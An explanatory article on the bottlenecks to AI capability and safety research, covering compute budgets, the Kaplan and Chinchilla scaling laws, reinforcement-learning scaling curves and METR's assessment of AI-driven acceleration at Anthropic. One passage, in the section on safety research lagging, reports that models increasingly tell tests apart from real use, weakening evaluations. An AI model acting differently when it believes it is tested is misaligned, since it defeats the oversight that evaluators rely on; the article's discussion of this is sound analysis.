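# What limits AI progress and what limits AI safety research: compute, data, algorithms and ideas

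## What does it mean to say that something limits AI progress or AI safety?

Companies build today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems from large amounts of computing power, text and skilled labour. How fast the systems improve depends on how fast these inputs grow, and researchers have long argued over which will run short first. People also argue about what limits AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to show that they do. Many think it lags behind the systems themselves. Some attribute this to a shortage of money, staff and computers, and others to a shortage of ideas, which money does not reliably buy. People in both debates use the word "bottleneck", but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

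### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The program computes these probabilities mostly by multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

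In pre-training, the first stage, the training software runs a passage of text through the model, compares the model's predicted probabilities for each next token with the token that actually came next, and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. It then works out which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

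Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and an automatic test, a person or another model scores each attempt. The software changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The data for this stage consists more of tasks and ways to score them than of text to imitate. Inference is running the model after training. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Recent "reasoning" models produce long intermediate steps this way before they answer.

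Every stage uses compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). In a simple design, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, so training takes about 6 in total. Pre-training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest real training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

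The invented model uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token at inference, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. That is negligible compared with the training run, but six billion such answers would use as much compute as the run did. Reinforcement learning requires both inference and training, since the model must generate every attempt, including the failures, before the software can adjust the model's weights.

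"Compute" therefore covers several budgets, and their relative importance has changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier gains largely to bigger models and to more data and compute in initial training. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute when models are used. A developer short of compute for initial training may still be able to improve its models in other ways.

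### When a constraint binds

An input is the binding constraint on an outcome when more of it would speed up the outcome and more of the other inputs would do little. This is a marginal test, so it depends on the effect of one more unit, regardless of how much the input has contributed so far.

Suppose every experiment in a laboratory takes one researcher and 50 chips for a week, and neither can replace the other. The laboratory can then run as many experiments per week as it has researchers or sets of 50 chips, whichever is fewer.

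| Researchers | Chips | Experiments per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4 |
| 20 | 200 | 4 |
| 10 | 250 | 5 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

Suppose each experiment needs one researcher and 50 chips. A laboratory with 10 researchers and 200 chips can run four experiments, which leaves six researchers with nothing to run. Hiring ten more researchers would not allow any more experiments, but adding 50 chips would allow a fifth. At 500 chips, all 10 researchers can run experiments, and any extra chips stand idle until the laboratory hires.

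Without the researchers in the first row there would be no experiments, but adding more researchers would not increase output. So evidence that an input mattered greatly in the past does not show that it binds now. Progress can also continue under a binding constraint. If the laboratory's stock of chips doubles every year, its output also doubles every year for as long as chips are the constraint.

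Real inputs are rarely this rigid. A researcher may find a method that needs fewer chips, and a developer may make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. Economists call the measure of how easily one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution. When replacement is possible, adding more of any input helps at least a little, so an input can be more or less of a bottleneck. What limits a laboratory also depends on the period considered, since it cannot change its stock of chips this week but can build a data centre over three years.

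### Three claims that share a word

The most familiar claim is that compute, data and algorithms set the pace of capability progress. TIME gave the usual version, that progress is "predictably driven by progress in three inputs". Compute and data can be counted, at least in principle. Algorithmic progress needs a definition, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a common one, in which better software reaches the same level of capability with less training compute. By this definition, a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles algorithmic efficiency.

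The claim also needs a measure of capability. One is loss, and another is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The time horizon measures difficulty only on well-specified tasks, mainly in software, and does not measure how long a model can work unattended. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now calls any value above 16 hours unreliable.

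Recent evidence shows that the list of three inputs leaves out the labour, human or automated, that produces algorithms and data. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed most of the speed-up, roughly 80% on a very uncertain estimate, to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. This is consistent with the claim about inputs, because AI assistance presumably works by producing better algorithms and data sooner.

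METR also saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But it had changed its mind several times during the work and had no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can check little of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's finding is only that it saw no input about to run out, so even if it is right, some input still sets Anthropic's pace.

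A different claim is that safety research lags behind capability. This compares two speeds without explaining why they differ. It is also harder to test, because researchers have no measure of safety progress as widely used as the time horizon is for capability. They can, however, describe the current state of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves afterwards, and that current techniques lower failure rates but not far enough for many high-stakes uses. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes the tests less trustworthy. All this supports the view that safety research has not caught up. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because a field can advance quickly and still fall short of what people need.

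The last claim is that unfinished safety work limits progress in AI capabilities. In this case, a developer has the chips, data and methods to continue but waits because it cannot show that the next model is safe enough. Unlike a shortage of chips, which stops a training run whatever the managers want, unfinished safety work stops one only if the developer, a regulator or a customer decides that it should.

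Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such a decision in an essay of 12 September 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he urged the industry to slow its work on capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. He takes it as given that safety lags behind, and he wants safety work to limit capabilities work more than he thinks it does now. METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier speed covers October, but its assessment ended less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to judge whether the call had any effect.

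The claim that safety work limits AI progress is in tension with the claim that it is falling further behind capability. If developers always waited for safety work, capability could not get far ahead of it, and the lag would stop growing. A growing lag is therefore a sign that safety work is not setting the pace. Whether unfinished safety work delays a company also depends on the other inputs. If the company would be waiting for chips anyway, finishing its safety tests a month early saves no time.

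### Resources or ideas

People who think safety research lags disagree about what it lacks. Some think the field is resource-limited, meaning that more money, people or compute would speed it up. Others think it is conceptually limited, meaning that it needs ideas or problem definitions that more resources do not reliably produce.

Suppose the imaginary laboratory has 10 researchers and 500 chips, enough for ten experiments a week, but each experiment also needs a question worth testing. If the staff can think of only three such questions a week, the laboratory does three useful experiments, and hiring more staff or building a second data centre doesn't change that. It may well run the other seven experiments anyway, which would make it look productive from outside.

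The example is too simple, because people come up with the questions. Twenty researchers might think of six good questions where ten thought of three, in which case the apparent shortage of ideas was a shortage of staff. So the dispute is largely about how dependably more people and money produce good ideas, and the answer may differ across the field. A larger budget can speed up running a known test on more models, but it would less dependably help researchers decide what counts as adequate evidence that a model is safe when the model can tell it is being tested.

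If resources limit safety research, governments and donors can narrow its lag behind capabilities by spending more. If ideas limit it, spending alone may do little, and slower capability progress becomes relatively more attractive because it gives people more time to think.

### Where the claim about inputs comes from

Two short texts shaped much of the current view that compute sets the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) named three factors that drive AI: algorithmic innovation, data and compute. Data included interactive environments as well as labelled examples. OpenAI measured only compute, saying that the other two are difficult to track. It estimated the number of operations used to train well-known systems, either by counting them from the published design or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually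 about a third. It aimed for estimates that were correct within a factor of two or three.

They found that from 2012 onwards, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold. A doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and better chips contributed less.

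OpenAI qualified the result, though later retellings tend to omit the qualifications. More compute seemed to improve performance predictably "within many current domains", but massive compute sometimes only exposed the weaknesses of current algorithms. An appendix listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which used roughly a nine-hundredth of the compute OpenAI estimated for a large translation system of the period. OpenAI also concluded that work on safety and misuse should start at once because capabilities might rise rapidly.

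The trend soon ended. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found that the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old rate would have given about ten doublings. Growth then continued at a slower rate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled about every five months. The two counts cover different systems, so they do not conflict.

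In the other text, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his examples, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Methods that relied on search or learning overtook these programs once computers were fast enough. This happened in chess in 1997, when a program built on massive search beat the world champion, and in Go about 20 years later. Sutton thought researchers kept making the mistake of relying on human knowledge because they planned as if their available compute would stay constant, while its cost kept falling.

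Sutton valued search and learning, which are themselves families of algorithms, because they keep improving as compute grows, so he was not arguing that algorithms are unimportant. He was advising researchers on which methods to pursue, and he did not estimate how much progress a given amount of compute would produce. Many readers took the essay as support for scaling large language models, although it never mentions them. In the week after it appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was already connecting it, in *A Better Lesson*, with a fashion among newcomers to the field for putting massive computing power into learning networks instead of designing specialised structures.

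Sutton has since questioned the use of his essay to justify language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that these models use massive computation but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake his essay described. Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton answered that in earlier cases, people who began with human knowledge became locked into it. They disagreed about which algorithm will make the best use of compute, but neither disputed that compute matters. Neither Sutton's essay nor OpenAI's post gave a formula for how much performance a given amount of compute yields.

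## What do scaling laws show about compute and data?

A scaling law is a formula of this kind. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measure each model's loss on text that was not in its training data. They plot the losses against parameters, tokens or compute and fit a curve to the points. If the curve passes close to the losses of larger models left out of the fit, they can use it to estimate the loss of an expensive training run before paying for it.

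The curve is usually a power law, which means that multiplying the input by ten always divides the loss, or some part of it, by the same number. The curve becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

### Kaplan's advice to build bigger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, set the pattern for later studies with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in parameters, tokens and compute, provided that the other two were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered much less, and changing its ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. When they held either model size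 or data fixed and increased the other, the gains diminished.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a large model on little text and training a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so training a very large model and stopping early was a better use of compute. This was true even though, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, their separate laws for data and parameters show loss falling slightly faster with data.

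Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Within two years, other companies had built models with up to 530 billion parameters but still trained them on roughly 300 billion tokens or fewer.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that their scaling laws must break down at some point. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^12 parameters and just under 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. The largest training runs have since used about a hundred times that much compute, and the team's advice on model size proved wrong at much smaller scales.

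### The Chinchilla law

At Google's laboratory DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. One was to train each model size for four different lengths of time and record which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. At every budget, loss plotted against size formed a valley, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too little text. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

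L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since even a perfect predictor can rarely be certain of the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. Only these last two terms can be reduced, so their sum is called the reducible loss.

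The best split follows from the formula and the cost of training, C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed budget, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). Putting that into the formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model term shrinks and the data term rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small increase in N lowers one term by exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

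α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α and β are equal, the developer should therefore choose N and D so that the two shortages cost the same. Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The amount of training text, D, is C/(6N), where C is compute and N is the number of parameters, so D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and as much text. The three methods gave exponents for parameters of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below Kaplan's 0.73.

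Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. As they had predicted, the smaller model did much better. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of harder tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also took about a quarter of the compute to run. The team had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and this may explain part of the gain, since it helped in smaller tests. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

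### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run, so a model that trained on few tokens stopped while its learning rate was still high and performed worse than it could have with a shorter schedule.

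Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan's result as it stood before his team adjusted it, then corrected the set-up in stages.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
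| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size instead, with no lowering of the rate | 0.50 |

Most of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents came from how Kaplan's team counted compute and from settings that suited large models better than small ones. The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the last set-up reached Hoffmann's exponent without it.

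Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers a model works with. These are a negligible share of a large model but can be half or more of a very small one. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate a study with Kaplan's model sizes and counting method, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In both explanations, effects peculiar to small models distorted Kaplan's trend, so its slope was a poor guide to larger models even though the data looked like a clean straight line. Correcting for those effects supports Hoffmann's split in both cases.

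The Chinchilla study also contained a mistake in the constants of its formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these runs badly. They also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20, the ratio the study's other two methods supported. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs.

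The constants had lost accuracy in rounding, and the fitting program had stopped too early because of a badly scaled error measure, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis under various disturbances and also found the advice on splitting compute robust.

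### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a developer has Chinchilla's training budget, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and then gets ten times as much compute. The table applies the corrected formula to different ways of using it.

| Budget and use | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget, best split | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 100% |
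| Ten times the budget, best split | 238 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 66% |
| Ten times the budget, all on a larger model | 730 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.112 | 72% |
| Ten times the budget, all on more text | 73 billion | 13.4 trillion | 0.113 | 72% |

With the best split, both reducible terms shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178) with these constants. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving it would take about 49 times the compute. The tenfold increase lowers the total loss by less than 3%, from 1.974 to 1.921, because no model can remove most of it.

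The lopsided choices are only slightly worse over one tenfold increase, so in the short run a developer can largely make up for a lack of text with a bigger model. This eventually stops working. If the developer could never get more than 1.3 trillion tokens, about 49% of the original reducible loss would remain however large the model became. The lack of text would then limit further improvement, unless the developer could get more out of the same text, for example by repeating it.

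The formula can also be used to estimate how much compute was wasted by following Kaplan's advice. With the best split between model size and training data, a developer could have matched Gopher's predicted loss using about half of Gopher's compute. DeepMind could have saved the other half without new chips or a new network design if it had known how to divide its compute.

### Where the fits stop being reliable

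The constants describe one mixture of text and one way of training. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the same formula to models of up to 600 million parameters trained on a newer collection of text, and got α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. With those exponents, ten times the compute leaves 67% of the reducible loss, almost the same as before, but the best split changes to about four times the parameters and two and a half times the text. The overall drop in loss from more compute seems to carry over better than the best split does, though these were small models, and Kaplan's team had already got the split wrong by relying on small models. Data quality may matter too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower with better data.

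"Compute-optimal" also refers only to training compute. A developer that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because each answer takes less compute. By the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size trained on twice the text has only about 3% more reducible loss than the optimal model and takes half as much compute to run.

A close fit to past runs is also weak evidence of which formula will hold for larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a variant on several sets of training runs. On one set, the two fitted almost equally well, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit). When they were used to predict the loss of larger models, however, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times the variant's. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen a slight curve in their results at high compute budgets, and warned that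 they might still be overestimating the best model size.

Extrapolation can also work very well. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers in particle physics fitted a law to runs below 10^19 FLOP and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The law predicted all five losses to within 1%. However, the models learned from particle data, not text, and the largest used 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is tiny by the standards of commercial language models. A developer planning the next large run still has to assume that nothing new happens between the scale of the fitted runs and the scale of the new one.

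### From loss to ability

Loss does not measure whether a model can fix a program or solve an equation, which is what users care about. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like sudden changes in ability. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%, yet their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 percentage points.

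Some of the apparent jumps come from the way tests score answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, while one at 90% solves 35% and one at 95% solves 60%, so steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden gain in the score. Researchers disagree about how many jumps come from scoring and how many reflect a real change once loss falls below some threshold.

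Many researchers have considered benchmark scores too noisy to forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute this. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and looked at twelve common benchmarks. Earlier forecasters had usually predicted the loss, or something like it, and then converted that into a score, so errors in the first step carried over into the second. The Apple team went straight from compute to accuracy. Writing Q for accuracy after correction for lucky guesses, they fitted

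−log Q = A/C^α

with separate constants for each benchmark. This gives an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens towards a perfect score. They fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

This is good evidence that average scores on familiar tests are predictable a short way ahead. It is weaker evidence about new abilities, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. They could not have used the curve to predict when models still scoring at chance would begin to succeed.

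How far ahead such forecasts work seems to depend on the test. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that predictions of how often a model would solve a set of problems were useful only if they came from models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models with only a thousandth of its compute, though on individual problems larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

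Those studies control how each model is trained. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 7,000 models that others had trained and released between 2022 and 2026. Most had been trained further after pre-training, using many different methods. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute fell below. This score is roughly what a skilled developer can get from that much compute. The researchers made the estimates from one period's models and tested them on the next period's.

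On four of the benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the boundary hardly moved, and at least 96% of the newer models still fell below it. On difficult competition mathematics it kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same pre-training compute. Before the later training, a model with more compute quite often scored below one with less, but the boundary for finished models rose much more consistently with compute. Compute seems to predict what developers can achieve with a model better than it predicts how well the model performs right after pre-training.

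Zhang and colleagues do not claim that compute alone explains the differences. Developers who can afford more compute may also have better data and more skilled staff, and a study of released models cannot fully separate the effects of the three.

### Has scaling stalled?

Scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by less than the one before. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, the first increase lowers it by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023, while each step costs more. Some people who say that scaling has stalled mean that each new generation of models improves by less than the last, but this would happen even if developers stayed exactly on the curve. To show that the law itself had failed, a critic would need large runs whose loss was clearly above the curve for comparable data and methods.

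A benchmark score that stops rising is poor evidence that AI progress has stalled in general. Scores flatten as they approach 100%, and sometimes earlier because popular tests contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Progress can also stop on one kind of task and continue on another. Zhang and colleagues found that some benchmarks had a stable ceiling that depended on model size, while the ceiling in mathematics kept moving. Someone who followed only the benchmarks with stable ceilings would think that methods had stopped improving.

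These replies are strong evidence against the claim that more compute no longer lowers the loss or raises scores, but weaker evidence about what will happen at the largest scales. The largest model in the Apple study was trained with about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 3,000 times less than the largest commercial runs, and independent researchers cannot afford to repeat the experiment at the size of those runs.

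Scaling laws also don't show whether the next tenfold increase in compute is worth its price. That depends on what a slightly lower loss lets a model do and what customers will pay for it, and the formula includes neither. A company could reasonably stop enlarging its pre-training runs while the law still held if the same compute brought larger gains in later training or at inference.

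## Does more compute still help when training relies on reinforcement learning and long reasoning?

The scaling laws for pre-training relate compute to the loss on text that people have written. They do not cover reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check or long reasoning at inference, the two methods behind much of the progress since late 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. During reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, which change as the model improves. Developers track the pass rate, the share of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100%. Long reasoning does not change the model's parameters.

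In February 2026, a manager at the data supplier Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a pre-trained base, and the improvement between them came entirely from later training. If so, a pre-training scaling law would predict no difference between the two.

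### The S-shaped curve

The largest public study of how this kind of training scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Working mostly at Meta, they used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The team held back 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps. They fitted the results with

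R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the pass rate that the run approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems.

To test it, they trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours but fitted the S-curve only to the first 50,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed it closely. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

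Some choices of method changed the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%, because rounding differences between the chips generating answers and those doing the training had been corrupting the updates. A better loss formula, which turns scores into parameter changes, also raised it substantially. Larger batches and longer answers slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute.

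Other choices mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. The clearest case was a streaming set-up in which some chips keep generating answers while others train the model, so fewer are idle. Different ways of averaging and normalising the scores also made little difference to the ceiling.

This division is less clear than it sounds. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe and then undid them one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved, even without the extra precision or the new loss formula. A fix may matter much less in a stable set-up than in a fragile one. Still, a developer whose run is close to its ceiling gains almost nothing from more compute used in the same way. Compute is no longer the limit at that point, and the developer needs a bigger model, a better method or different tasks.

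### Why the shape of the curve matters

Suppose a run starts at a 20% pass rate, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from one to the other after 10 units of compute, with B = 1. An analyst who sees only the results at 10 and 100 units of compute might instead fit a power law, in which the failure rate shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Units of compute | S-curve | Power law |
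|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 30 | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1,000 | 59.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 76.9% |

Between 10 and 100 units, the curves are less than two points apart, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy data. At 10,000 units, they are 17 points apart. An analyst who trusted the power law would pay for 100 times more compute and gain less than four points.

Several developers describe a third shape, in which scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In April 2026, Meta reported such gains for its Muse Spark model, measured on the problems used for training. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give steady log-linear gains over many thousands of steps. Both companies are describing their own products. Because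 a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, the straight line is probably the middle of an S-curve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code, and fitted both curves to the first 200 steps. Both curves fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. When the team continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line and the mixed run levelled off. A developer could hardly have predicted from the first 200 steps which run would level off.

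Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. When models from two families were trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. Trained models often solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training had made them rely on the methods they already used most and drop some rare ones that occasionally worked. But on one task that the original model almost never solved, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

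In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also found that scaling was partly predictable in two simulated games. They could predict performance at up to 100 times the compute of their small runs, but only after they replaced the game score with a rating based on how often one trained agent beat another. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. The agents were small game-playing networks, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

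### The argument that gains will become too expensive

Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, accepts that more compute still improves reasoning models but argues that further gains will soon be too expensive. He started with two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. About 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is roughly half as steep, he concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A chart for o3, the next model, showed a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

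The 10,000 figure is approximate, and a small error in reading the chart changes it a lot. The full climb requires 10,000 times the compute if each hundredfold increase adds 30 points, but about 4,300 times if it adds 33.

Ord attributed the recent gains to how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. When it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training, an increase of about 9%. When it uses as much as pre-training, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that of pre-training, which is 5.5 times as much. He read a chart from xAI as showing that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 already used as much compute as pre-training by July 2025, and thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's model of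 August 2025, before further gains required large increases in total compute.

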